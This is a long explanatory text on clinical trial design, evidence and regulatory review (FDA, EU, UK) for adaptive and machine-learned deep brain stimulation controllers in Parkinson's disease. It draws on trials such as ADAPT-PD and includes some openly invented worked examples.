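| C | +1.5, from a model alone | None at 2.9 mA, its usual setting | +1.2 to +1.8 | Don't test |

Candidate A goes first despite having the smallest estimated gain. B might be better, but its interval includes losses larger than the margin, so the team should record more sessions with amplitudes close to those B would choose. C has the narrowest interval only because the model assigns little uncertainty to 2.9 mA, an amplitude the patient has never received. The clinician would first have to try that amplitude by hand and watch for side effects, and the team would then refit the model with the new recordings.

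## Running the trials in patients

An estimate from recordings can help a team choose which controller to try first. Human testing then goes in stages, and patients spend longer on the controller, with less supervision, at each stage. The table gives a sequence for the invented DBS controller. The numerical thresholds are also invented, but most of the steps come from real trials.

| Stage | Entry conditions | Comparators | Stopping rules |
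|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised clinic sessions, minutes to hours | Device has passed bench tests; patient has tolerated every amplitude the controller may choose | Patient's continuous setting; a dual-threshold rule; no stimulation, if the patient can bear it | A side effect lasts more than a minute; a fault fails to trigger fallback |
| A week at home with remote monitoring | No unresolved side effect in the clinic; patient or carer can switch to continuous stimulation | Same patient's previous week on continuous stimulation | Injury from a fall; on-time 2 hours below baseline over 3 days; patient's request |
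| Blinded crossover, weeks per setting | Two weeks without changes to drugs or settings | Continuous and dual-threshold stimulation, each tuned for as long as the learned controller | Patient may end a period early; enrolment pauses if 2 of the first 20 patients have a serious device-related event |
| Pivotal trial at several hospitals | Controller locked; margin and analysis fixed in advance | Same as in the crossover | Independent board reviews harms on set dates |
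| Follow-up for years | Everyone who started the pivotal trial | Patients who returned to continuous stimulation | Falls, faults or switches back become more frequent |

### Sessions in the clinic

The shortest tests compare settings within one visit. *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (2014) describes a method in which patients receive adaptive, continuous and no stimulation, in an order that varies between patients. Each setting runs for at least five minutes before the assessment. Adaptive and continuous stimulation use the same voltage, pulse width and frequency, so only the timing differs. Patients don't know which setting they are on, and neither do the independent experts who score the videos.

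In eight patients, motor scores improved by 66% with adaptive stimulation when the assessor knew the setting and by 50% when the assessor did not. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since video raters could not score stiffness, which an examiner judges by moving the limb. Even so, the gap suggests how far unblinded ratings can overstate a benefit. The device also stimulated progressively less although the threshold stayed the same, so a trial of a few minutes may be too short for the loop to settle.

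Louie and colleagues used a stopping rule when choosing control signals for their gait study. Patients sat for their first minute on each new adaptive setting and told the team if anything felt wrong. If the problem lasted for another minute, the team went back to the usual setting and moved on to the next candidate. Three of the five patients had side effects: involuntary movements, disturbed vision and a pulling sensation in the jaw. All three side effects stopped on the usual setting. The abstract reports no adverse events, so the team evidently didn't count these. Tuning took an average of 6.4 visits of about five hours, or 32 hours per patient.

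*Cognitive effects of adaptive deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* describes a longer supervised session, in which 16 patients showed no significant fluctuations in attention, language or memory during eight hours of adaptive stimulation. Only four patients received continuous stimulation for comparison. The session took place six days after surgery, when beta power is typically far below its later level, so the controller may behave differently once beta power recovers.

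### The first week at home

Clinic sessions don't cover nights, missed pills or most falls. The Duke team's four patients, for example, used their learned controllers only under supervision. Before a patient goes home with a controller, the patient or a carer must be able to end automatic control without help. On Medtronic's system, pausing adaptive stimulation from the handset returns the device to a fixed level the clinician has chosen.

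The best record of this stage is the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) on ADAPT-PD, the pivotal trial of Medtronic's threshold rules. Clinicians had up to two months to adjust each patient's adaptive settings, and patients spent part of that time at home. During this period, 39 of 70 patients (56%) had a stimulation-related adverse event, most often involuntary movements or worse Parkinson's symptoms. Adaptive stimulation was temporarily paused in 25 patients. These rules were simple and had few parameters, so a team testing a learned controller should expect at least as many calls from patients about such problems.

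Stopping rules for tests at home should account for normal day-to-day variation in symptoms. Suppose a patient's daily on-time varies with a standard deviation of 2 hours. Even if the controller made no difference, a rule that stops the test after any day at least 2 hours below baseline would stop 70% of patients within a week. Applying the same threshold to three-day averages would stop only about 8% over two three-day periods. The clinic should still act at once on an injury, a fault or a patient's request.

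### Four blinded crossovers

In a crossover trial, each patient tries every setting in random order, so differences between patients largely cancel out. Four small crossover trials have compared adaptive with continuous stimulation at home.

| Trial | Patients in the blinded home phase | Time on each setting | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2024 | 4 | Blocks of 2 to 7 days | About 50% improvement in the most bothersome symptom |
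| Newronika pilot | 15 | 2 weeks | 12.0 good hours a day on adaptive, 11.2 on continuous |
| Nine-patient pilot, 2025 | 9 | 1 month | No significant difference |
| Gait study, 2026 | 3 | 8 to 10 days | Fewer falls, more stiffness |

The first, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2024), had the fairest comparator. In *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2023), Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues report on a three-patient version of the same trial. A specialist had tuned each patient's continuous stimulation for 11 to 31 months beforehand. The team then used statistics and machine learning to search for a control signal that still worked while the stimulator was on. Beta tracked symptoms at home in only one of five hemispheres. The best signal was a narrow gamma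 rhythm at half the stimulation frequency. This rhythm strengthens when levodopa is working, so the device lowered the stimulation amplitude when gamma rose.

All three patients in that version spent less time with their most bothersome symptom, and the effect was statistically significant in each. This is good evidence that the treatment helped these men, but it comes from many days of data on only three people. Adaptive stimulation used about 15% more energy than continuous stimulation in waking hours and 35% more at night. The controller kept the amplitude high at night because gamma disappears during sleep.

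The nine-patient pilot, *Chronic adaptive versus conventional DBS response patterns in Parkinson's disease*, used a dual-threshold rule on beta. On-time was somewhat better on continuous stimulation, while troublesome involuntary movements and motor scores were somewhat better on adaptive stimulation, but none of these differences was significant. Continuous stimulation had an estimated 29% probability of a clinically important advantage in on-time, and adaptive stimulation had a 7.5% probability of one in motor scores. Nine patients are too few to settle the comparison. If on-time differences varied between patients as much as they did in ADAPT-PD, the difference would have had to exceed three hours a day for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

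*Chronic adaptive versus conventional deep brain stimulation in Parkinson’s disease* (Isaias, Marceglia and colleagues) reports Newronika's double-blind pilot in 15 patients, whose device adjusted the current every minute in proportion to beta. At home, 80% of them did better on adaptive stimulation, and 80% chose to continue with it. An earlier conference abstract, *Adaptive vs Conventional Chronic Deep Brain Stimulation* (Isaias, Marceglia and colleagues, 2024), gives the preference as 90%, which isn't a whole number of patients out of 15. It also reports that average good on-time differed by only 0.8 hours a day between adaptive and conventional stimulation.

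According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the European study was not designed to show superiority. The company's pivotal trial, ADVENT, is meant to test that. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the trial, *Investigating Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Management (ADVENT)*, as a randomized, double-blind crossover. It began recently and has no results yet.

In the gait study, three of the five patients completed the blinded home phase. Of the other two, one lived too far away and one had become dependent on a wheelchair. Each of the three tried continuous stimulation and two adaptive settings, one raising the amplitude as the opposite leg swung forward and one lowering it. Raising it made a day with fewer falls more likely, with an odds ratio of 4.35. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 20.22, so the true effect could be very small or very large.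 One patient had no falls on any setting, so the fall result comes from only two people. Patients were also less likely to report improved stiffness on either adaptive setting, and one had more freezing episodes.

### Carry-over and blinding

The effects of one setting may persist into the next period. Suppose a patient alternates between two settings, and each day the benefit moves half the remaining distance to the level that the active setting would eventually produce. The table gives the share of the true difference between the settings that the trial would measure.

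| Days per period | Using every day | Leaving out the first 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | Not possible |
| 7 | 59% | 92% |
| 9 | 68% | 94% |
| 14 | 79% | 97% |
| 30 | 90% | 99% |

Carry-over of this kind would make the San Francisco result too small, so it can't explain the benefit there. But short blocks would also hide a harm that builds up slowly, such as a gradual loss of balance.

Some trials add a washout, a gap without treatment between periods. In a depression trial, *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, patients had two days of washout before each two-week period of real or sham stimulation. If the effect of stimulation had a half-life of one day, a quarter of it would remain after that gap. Two days without stimulation would also be hard on many people with Parkinson's disease, so it is usually better to leave out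 the first few days of data from each period. The depression trial let patients or researchers end a period early and move to the next. If a DBS trial allows this, the analysis should count a period that a patient ends because of poor symptom control as a failure, because dropping it would remove the controller's worst results.

Blinding is difficult because patients can often feel what the device is doing. According to the NIH's *Self-adjusting brain pacemaker may help reduce Parkinson's disease symptoms* (2024), three of the four San Francisco patients could often guess when they were on adaptive stimulation because their symptoms had improved. A correct guess can raise a patient's expectations and so affect later ratings, though it isn't a flaw in itself when it is based on real improvement. Newronika's patients knew that they were receiving two kinds of stimulation, but not which was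 which.

The handset can also reveal the setting. Medtronic's patient app shows adaptive screens when it connects to a device with the feature on, so a blinded trial needs a version that looks the same in every period. In the gait study, one researcher held the randomization list and programmed every device, and nobody else on the team knew the settings. Teams should also ask patients to guess their setting and explain why, since a guess based on tingling is more concerning than one based on walking better.

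### ADAPT-PD

ADAPT-PD is the largest trial of adaptive DBS so far. Its main journal report, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), covers 68 patients. The FDA document covers 85 because it includes a second group of 17 who used directional stimulation. All the patients already had Medtronic implants, responded to DBS in their doctor's opinion, and were stable on continuous stimulation and medication.

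Patients spent about a month on continuous stimulation, then up to two months having the two adaptive modes adjusted. Those who found both modes acceptable spent 30 days in each, in random order, without knowing which was which. Those who found only one acceptable spent 30 days in that one. They could then continue with their preferred mode for about ten months.

The journal labels the trial nonrandomized because only the order of the two adaptive modes was randomized. All patients had continuous stimulation first and knew when it ended, so any difference between adaptive and continuous stimulation could partly reflect expectation, the passage of time or the extra clinic visits. The adaptive modes also had a fresh round of tuning, while the continuous settings had to stay the same.

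| Main group | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 68 | 68 |
| Began set-up | 52 | 52 |
| Mode set up successfully | 43 | 46 |
| Found the mode acceptable and entered evaluation | 35 | 40 |
| Met the on-time goal, of those evaluated | 79% | 91% |
| Lower confidence limit | 59% | 76% |
| Met the goal, counting those who rejected the mode as failures | 64% | 79% |
| Lower confidence limit | 46% | 63% |
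| Change in good on-time (hours a day, ± standard error) | +0.6 ± 0.6 | +1.3 ± 0.5 |
| Change in off-time (hours a day, ± standard error) | −0.7 ± 0.6 | −1.6 ± 0.4 |

Good on-time means the hours when symptoms are well controlled without troublesome involuntary movements. The trial's goal was for at least 50% of patients to keep their good on-time within a set margin of its level on continuous stimulation. If the patients who rejected a mode are counted, the lower limit for the single-threshold mode falls below 50%.

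#### Who left the trial

Of the 85 people, 34 eventually left the study, 25 of them before the evaluation phase. Twelve had no usable signal or could not be set up, and six did better on continuous stimulation. Seven had trouble with travel, visits or other study requirements. Five found the study too stressful or worried about going without medication, three left for other reasons, and one died from choking, which the investigators judged unrelated to the device.

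An April 2026 review, *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, attributes all 23 early exits from the main group to intolerance or poor signals, but the FDA's list shows that some patients left for practical reasons. The review makes a sounder point that the later satisfaction scores come only from patients who stayed in the study, because those who went back to continuous stimulation left.

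#### The post hoc margin

The original margin was one standard deviation of the patients' own data, so the more the results varied, the lower the pass mark became. The FDA found during its review that this could make a false positive more likely, and the analysis changed to a fixed margin of two hours a day. The FDA considers the new margin stricter. This fits the standard errors in the table, which imply a standard deviation of a little over three hours.

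The threshold was changed after the data were collected, so the FDA treated the results as descriptive, not as a formal test. The journal abstract reports that both modes met the performance goal with the post hoc threshold, which is accurate but easy to misread as a confirmed result.

Two hours is also a generous margin, because the FDA considers a change of one hour a day clinically significant. A patient could lose nearly twice that and still count as a success. The requirement that 50% of patients succeed is met if the median patient loses less than two hours. If adaptive stimulation made no difference on average and individual changes had an SD of 3.3 hours, about 73% of patients would still succeed. The single-threshold result of 79% is not much better. The dual-threshold result is more impressive, and its average gain of 1.3 hours is clinically significant, but because the comparison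 was unblinded, it's unclear how much of the gain came from the controller.

Quality of life, speech and sleep scores were close to their levels on continuous stimulation. The wrist sensor's scores did not correlate with the standard measures. The FDA suggests that the sensor may have been insensitive to small changes, or that a single wrist can't represent the whole body. The lack of correlation is a problem for the earlier proposal to check a decoder against a wrist sensor at home, and a good reason to use a symptom diary as well.

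#### Energy

The journal abstract reports a 15% fall in stimulation energy in the single-threshold mode, with a nominal P value of 0.01. The FDA gives the same 15%, plus 13% for the dual-threshold mode, and calls neither result clinically significant. The two accounts are compatible, because the P value does not confirm an effect. The plan allowed a formal test of energy only after a valid test of the main endpoint, which the trial did not have.

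The saving was also small. Energy is proportional to the square of the current, so a 15% saving corresponds to a current only about 8% lower. The saving didn't necessarily extend battery life, either. The FDA estimates that the median patient's battery life improved by 5% a year in the dual-threshold mode and worsened by 4% a year in the single-threshold mode, partly because the single-threshold mode samples the brain signal four times as often.

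#### Adverse events

Stimulation-related events were concentrated in the set-up period. The last column gives the number of events in each phase divided by the approximate time patients spent in that phase.

| Phase | Patients | Events | Events per patient per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous baseline, about 1 month | 85 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive set-up, up to 2 months | 70 | 75 | At least 0.5 |
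| Evaluation, 1 month per mode | 60 | 23 | 0.2 |
| Long-term follow-up, about 10 months | 59 | 24 | 0.04 |

The long-term rate was about the same as on continuous stimulation, although the patients who tolerated adaptive stimulation worst had left by then. Across the whole trial, 15 patients had 23 serious adverse events of any cause. Two of these, a fall and a spinal fracture in the same patient, were classed as device-related. Both happened in the optional extension after the ten-month follow-up, so they are consistent with the journal abstract, which reports no serious device events through long-term follow-up.

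#### Ten months later

Of the 45 patients in the main group who entered evaluation, 44 chose to continue with adaptive stimulation, and 40 completed the follow-up. Their quality-of-life scores stayed close to baseline. All 38 who answered the final questionnaire were very or somewhat satisfied. These results are encouraging for people who liked the treatment from the start, but the 38 respondents were just over half of the 68 patients who enrolled.

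The choice of patients affects the results in both directions. Participants already had about 12 good hours a day and fewer than three hours of off-time on continuous stimulation, so they had little room to improve. People who do poorly on continuous stimulation might gain more, but the trial did not enrol them. The trial also doesn't show how well adaptive stimulation would work in newly implanted patients, whose clinicians have to choose contacts, medication and adaptive limits all at once. Excluding people who couldn't tolerate the adaptive modes probably made the results look better than they would in ordinary practice.

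### Control groups in pain and epilepsy

EVOKE, a trial of spinal cord stimulation for chronic back and leg pain, avoided several of these problems. It randomized 134 people to ECAP-controlled or fixed-output stimulation from the same type of device, with patients and investigators blinded. Each person stayed in one group, so there was no carry-over between treatments. At three months, 82% of the ECAP group and 60% of the fixed-output group had at least halved their pain without increasing their pain medication; at 12 months, the figures were 83% and 61%. This is the strongest evidence that an adaptive neurostimulator does better than a fixed one, though the trial tested a simple feedback rule and used a self-reported outcome. Nine patients had a lead migration.

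Trials of the RNS System for epilepsy show why a control group matters. In the pivotal trial, 191 people received either real or sham stimulation after implantation. During the blinded period, seizures fell by 38% in the treated group and 17% in the sham group. The later post-approval study followed 324 people, all with stimulation on, and the median reduction in seizures was 82% at three years. Without a sham group, nobody can tell how much of that reduction came from stimulation and how much from drug changes, natural variation or people who did badly dropping out. The study is more useful as evidence about safety and performance in ordinary practice.

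A learned controller also needs to be compared with a well-tuned threshold rule. None of the trials described here made that comparison, and it would take many patients. With the variation seen in ADAPT-PD, a crossover trial needs about 90 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one hour a day in on-time. Detecting a half-hour difference, which may be a more realistic gain over a threshold rule, takes about 340. A trial would also need about 340 patients to have the same chance of showing that a learned controller is no more than half an hour worse than continuous stimulation, if the two are really equal.

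### How many patients it takes to rule out a rare harm

If a harm affects a share p of patients, the chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with seeing no cases:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Patients, none of whom had the harm | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 40 | 7% |
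| 85 | 3.5% |
| 324 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If none of 40 patients has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Ruling out a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients, far more than any trial of adaptive stimulation has enrolled. In ADAPT-PD, one of 85 patients had serious device-related events, so the true rate could be as high as about 5.5%.

These limits also apply only to the period the trial covers. The ten-month follow-up in ADAPT-PD totals about 47 patient-years. Even with no serious device-related event in that time, the true rate could be about six per 100 patients per year. Retraining makes it harder to collect enough safety data, because data from one version of a learned controller don't automatically apply to the next.

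A stopping rule can also miss uncommon harms in small groups. A rule that pauses enrolment when two of the first 20 patients have a serious device-related event would do so about 82% of the time if the true event rate were 15%, but only about 6% of the time if it were 2%.

The hardest harms to detect are those that people with Parkinson's disease already suffer, such as falls. In ADAPT-PD, 40% of patients had a fall, and three of the 85 had a serious one. If a learned controller doubled the rate of serious falls from 3.5% to 7%, a trial would need about 630 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Without a control group, doctors would probably attribute most of the extra falls to the disease.

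## Passing regulatory review and changing the software afterwards

After finishing its trials, a device maker still needs a regulator's permission to sell the device, which in the United States comes from the FDA. No learned controller for a brain implant appears to have gone through this review. The closest precedent is Medtronic's adaptive DBS feature, which the FDA approved on 20 February 2025. It consists of the two hand-written threshold rules tested in the ADAPT-PD trial.

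### One supplement to a 1997 approval

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Implanted brain stimulators belong to class III, the highest, which generally requires premarket approval (PMA). The maker has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its stated use. After approval, the maker applies for significant changes through PMA supplements.

Medtronic's PMA dates from July 1997 and at first covered stimulation of the thalamus on one side of the brain for tremor. Supplements added Parkinson's disease in 2002, epilepsy in 2018 and the current Percept family of implants from 2020. Supplement S478 added adaptive stimulation. The FDA sets out this history and its reasoning in its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025).

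S478 was a panel-track supplement, the type used for significant changes that need substantial clinical data. The FDA received it on 17 April 2024, according to the database entry *Stimulator, Electrical, Implanted, For Parkinsonian Symptoms*, and the review took 309 days. Despite the name, no advisory panel met, because the FDA judged that its neurology panel had already reviewed substantially the same information.

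Medtronic shipped its Percept implants with the adaptive program built in but switched off. After approval, clinics could use a new version of the programming software to switch it on, without surgery, in people who already had the implant. A learned controller could reach patients the same way, even if it were faulty.

| Type of evidence | What Medtronic submitted |
|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | Nothing new, because earlier studies of the hardware still applied |
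| Software | Verification and validation of the clinician's and patient's programs |
| Regression testing | Runs of the whole system with unmodified implants, to check that it still worked as expected |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | A risk assessment, with tests, of interference that stops the device from reading the brain signal |
| Clinical | ADAPT-PD, with 85 patients |

The interference assessment identified a risk that, in people with two implanted stimulators, one device could pick up the other's pulses and adjust its output to them instead of to the brain signal. ADAPT-PD had excluded such patients, so the labelling tells clinicians not to use adaptive stimulation in anyone with more than one stimulator.

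The FDA did not require new bench or animal studies for this new way of controlling brain stimulation, reasoning that the pulses were unchanged and that the amplitude always stayed between limits set by a clinician. Reviewers could also see the whole control rule, since ten settings, including two thresholds, two amplitude limits and the speed of each ramp, define nearly everything it does. The software accepts an upper limit anywhere from 0 to 25.5 mA, while the average in the trial was about 3 mA, so the protection depends heavily on the clinician choosing the limit well.

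The FDA concluded that the data gave reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness "for carefully selected patients". It did not conclude that adaptive stimulation was better than continuous stimulation, and it wrote that the trial's limitations ruled out a definitive answer. It also could not identify which patients would benefit. The approval therefore supports only the claim that adaptive stimulation is an acceptable extra option for people who already do well on DBS.

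Much of the case relied on precautions, including the patient's ability to pause the adaptive mode. The FDA also wanted clinics to allow enough time for set-up, see patients regularly in the first two months, when problems were most common in the trial, and offer prompt unscheduled visits. Each supplement has its own approval order containing the formal conditions. In its order for S482, another supplement to the same PMA, the FDA limited sales to prescription use and required the labelling to specify the training or experience practitioners need.

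Smaller changes also go back to the FDA for review. The same programming software also serves people with dystonia under a humanitarian device exemption, a separate route for rare conditions. There, the FDA took 89 days to clear a fix to version 3.0 in 2022, according to its record, and 70 days to approve updates to version 5.0 in late 2025. At that pace, a maker that retrained its controller four times a year could spend most of the year waiting for decisions.

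### What the 2023 guidance leaves open

The FDA guidance on closed-loop devices gives no specific advice on machine learning or long-term use in an implant, and a learned DBS controller needs both. It refers makers who use machine learning to the Q-Submission program, through which a company can ask the agency questions and meet its staff before applying. Makers of a learned controller should use the program before the pivotal trial, because a disagreement about the comparator or the success margin is very expensive to fix afterwards. Medtronic's experience with its post hoc margin illustrates this risk.

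The guidance asks makers to describe the model, its training and its data. Some of its general advice is also harder to follow for a learned controller. The FDA wants a clear and consistent way to assess safety and performance, whatever the design method, and specifications that let engineers find the root cause of a failure.

With a threshold rule, an engineer can read the cause from the log. For example, the amplitude rose because beta was 31 and the threshold was 30. With a neural network, the log has to contain every input and the exact software version so that the engineer can replay the decision and change one input at a time to find out which ones mattered. This may show that a heartbeat artefact triggered the rise, but it may not show why training made the network so sensitive to it. Logging which safety limits were applied, and when, would also help.

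Another warning in the guidance concerns rules based on clinical evidence. If clinicians in a study adjusted treatment hourly and the device adjusts it far more often, the maker has to consider the possible effects of the difference. That difference would be extreme for a DBS controller trained to imitate clinicians. A clinician might change a patient's settings every three months, while a controller that updates every five seconds makes about 1.6 million decisions in that time.

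### Technical standards

Regulators rely on consensus standards for much of the detail. Following one spares the maker from inventing and defending its own method, but it doesn't guarantee approval.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves to the maker of a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1-10 | How to develop a closed-loop controller: response times, disturbances, fallback modes | How to show that the training data were adequate |
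| ISO 14971 | Risk management for any device: finding hazards, estimating and reducing risks, monitoring after sale | How much risk is acceptable |
| ISO 14708-3 | Safety of implantable neurostimulators, including electrical harm, heat and outside interference | Whether the controller's choices help the patient |

The IEC standard is part of a family for medical electrical equipment outside the body, while the ISO 14708 series covers active implants. A DBS maker therefore borrows the IEC method for its control loop and uses ISO 14708-3 for the implant. The FDA also accepts an equivalent to the IEC method.

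Another standard, ISO 13485, covers the company's quality system, meaning how it documents designs, handles complaints and controls changes. US regulations have incorporated it by reference since 2 February 2026, so American and European manufacturers now follow much the same quality rules. The standard matters for retraining because the company has to be able to trace which data and code produced each version.

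### The FDA's advice on AI

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering a product from design to maintenance after sale. The draft addresses user interfaces, risk and data, and gives examples of the documents a maker should submit (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it applies to any device with at least one AI-enabled function. That would include a learned controller.

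The draft is still not final. The FDA had it on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026 and moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027, Taylor (2026) reported in October in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Until it is final, makers can use it as a sign of what reviewers are likely to ask, but the agency could still change it.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or similar content. A controller that outputs one amplitude is a different kind of system, so the document may be less relevant than it sounds. The proposed framework considers how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A DBS controller would rank high on independence and fairly high on potential harm, although its possible outputs all lie in a narrow range that a clinician has already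 tested.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Retraining a learned controller would ordinarily require a supplement, because the new version could behave differently in ways that affect safety. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer get some changes approved in advance. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress explicitly authorized it in December 2022. The FDA then issued final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, from August 2025, covers devices on the PMA route as well as those on the routes for lower-risk devices.

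A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. According to FDA slides, an authorised plan counts as a technological characteristic of the device, so the maker can't revise it without telling the FDA. Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* that the final guidance also has a section on version control. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found little difference between the draft and final guidance in the kinds of change the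 agency would consider. The guidance's title changed from referring to machine learning to referring to AI in general.

Suppose the FDA has approved the hypothetical DBS controller, with its safety layer, as a neural network of fixed size that takes the last 20 seconds of beta activity as input. The plan allows only the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to change, and new weights must pass the protocol.

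| Proposed change | Allowed under the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on recordings from more patients | Yes, if it passes the protocol | The plan describes this change and how to test it |
| Refit the network to one patient after a lead migration | No | The protocol tests one version for everybody, so it can't validate a personal one |
| Add a wrist sensor as an input | No | New hardware and new faults |
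| Raise the ceiling from 3.0 to 3.5 mA | No | It removes a protection that the approval relied on |
| Let the network change pulse timing | No | Evidence about amplitude doesn't cover timing |
| Treat essential tremor | No | A new use needs its own clinical evidence |
| Loosen a pass mark after a version fails | No | It changes the plan itself |

The maker could have asked for the second change at the start by adding a protocol for personal versions. Some of the other changes would be poor candidates for any plan because nobody could specify in advance a test that would replace a clinical trial. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

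The invented protocol has four steps:

1. Retrain on the development patients' recordings, old and new. Keep a sealed test set of 100 patients from hospitals that supplied no training data.
2. Repeat the perturbation plan and the hardware fault tests, with the original pass criteria.
3. Compare the new version with the originally approved one on the sealed set. The measure is the gap between the amplitude the controller chooses and the one a clinician found best for that patient in that drug state.
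4. Run the new version silently in 20 volunteers for two weeks, then let it control stimulation in them, then in 200 patients, then in everyone. Keep the old version on the device so that the clinic can restore it.

The second and fourth steps are there partly because the third relies on recordings alone.

The pass marks apply to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The average gap may grow by at most 0.02 mA overall, and by at most 0.05 mA among patients with leads in either target. An invented retraining produces these results, where a negative change is an improvement:

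| Group | Patients | Change in average gap (mA) | 95% interval | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | −0.02 | −0.04 to 0.00 | 0.02 | Pass |
| Pallidal leads | 25 | +0.03 | −0.01 to +0.07 | 0.05 | Fail |

The new version is better on average but may be worse for people with pallidal leads. Under the plan as written, the maker can't release it to anyone. Releasing it only to patients with subthalamic leads would put two versions in use, an arrangement the FDA never reviewed. The maker could retrain with more pallidal recordings or apply for a supplement.

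Retraining until a version passes would make the test unreliable. A version whose true loss equals the 0.02 mA margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. If the maker tries 20 such versions and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts on each sealed set and require the maker to report all of them.

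Small losses can also accumulate. If each of ten updates made the controller 0.01 mA worse, every loss would be within the margin, but the total would be 0.1 mA, five times the margin. The protocol avoids this by comparing every update with the version the FDA first approved.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that most makers of AI-enabled devices had no predetermined change control plan and called this a "missed opportunity". Going without one may be reasonable for a maker whose algorithm rarely changes. Makers of learned DBS controllers have more reason to use one, because leads move, signals drift and the first training set will be small.

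### Learning inside the implant

All of this assumes that engineers retrain the controller outside the body and test it before release. A controller that keeps learning inside the implant changes without that testing. If 1,000 implants each updated themselves nightly, they would produce 365,000 versions a year, each used by one patient for one day.

The FDA guidance does not rule out updates that software makes automatically, but writing a protocol for them is difficult. At home, the device can check a new version against beta activity but not against how the patient feels. Its data also depend on the stimulation it chooses, so a controller that drifts towards low amplitudes collects fewer recordings at high ones and has less evidence that could correct the drift. After a patient falls, investigators would need to know which version was running that day, so the implant has to store or transmit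 every version.

A narrower form of learning would be easier to approve. Suppose the network stays locked and the implant adjusts only two numbers, a scale factor for the beta reading and an offset, each with 20 permitted values. That makes 400 possible controllers. Engineers can run all of them through the simulated cohort and the fault tests before approval, and the FDA can review every controller the device could use. The device would still need a limit on how fast the numbers change, because rescaling can hide a worsening disease, as in the one-millimetre example.

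### The European Union

Medtronic's adaptive feature went on sale in Japan in May 2020 and in Europe in January 2025, a month before the US approval. In Europe, makers choose a notified body instead of applying to a central agency like the FDA. A notified body is a private certifier, designated by a national authority, that examines the technical file and the quality system.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation places all active implants in class III, the highest. Its Rule 22 also places therapeutic devices in class III if their built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment, and gives closed-loop systems as an example. This doesn't affect DBS implants, which are already in class III, but it can raise the class of systems worn outside the body.

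The maker needs the notified body's approval for a change that could affect safety or performance. The regulation has no direct equivalent of the FDA's change control plan, but the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a similar provision. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes the maker specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. Makers of such systems must meet requirements for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. If a system keeps learning, they must also take measures against feedback loops in which biased outputs become future inputs. A learned DBS controller would fall under these rules, but a threshold rule written entirely by people probably would not, because the Act's definition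 of AI is not meant to cover such programs.

The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028. A company starting a pivotal trial of a learned controller now would probably finish after either date, so it should collect the required records from the beginning.

### The United Kingdom

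British law still rests on older EU directives, which also put active implants under the strictest controls. Great Britain continues to accept the EU's CE mark, so a maker with a European certificate can usually sell there without a second full review. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. Stricter duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025.

The UK regulator, the MHRA, has worked closely with the FDA on changes to AI software. In October 2023 the two agencies and Health Canada published joint principles for change control plans, under which plans should be focused, based on risk and evidence, and transparent to users. In October 2026 US and UK officials discussed new frameworks for generative AI at a conference in Boston, as the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reported in *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*,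 but those frameworks are aimed at a different kind of product from learned neurostimulation controllers.

### How insulin systems took another route

Automated insulin delivery is the most widely used closed-loop treatment that patients run at home, and the FDA regulates it more flexibly than DBS. The first such system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, went through PMA in 2016 as a single class III product. The agency then created class II categories for the separate components: glucose sensors in 2018, pumps in early 2019 and controllers in December 2019. Each category has "special controls", specific requirements for accuracy, data exchange and testing.

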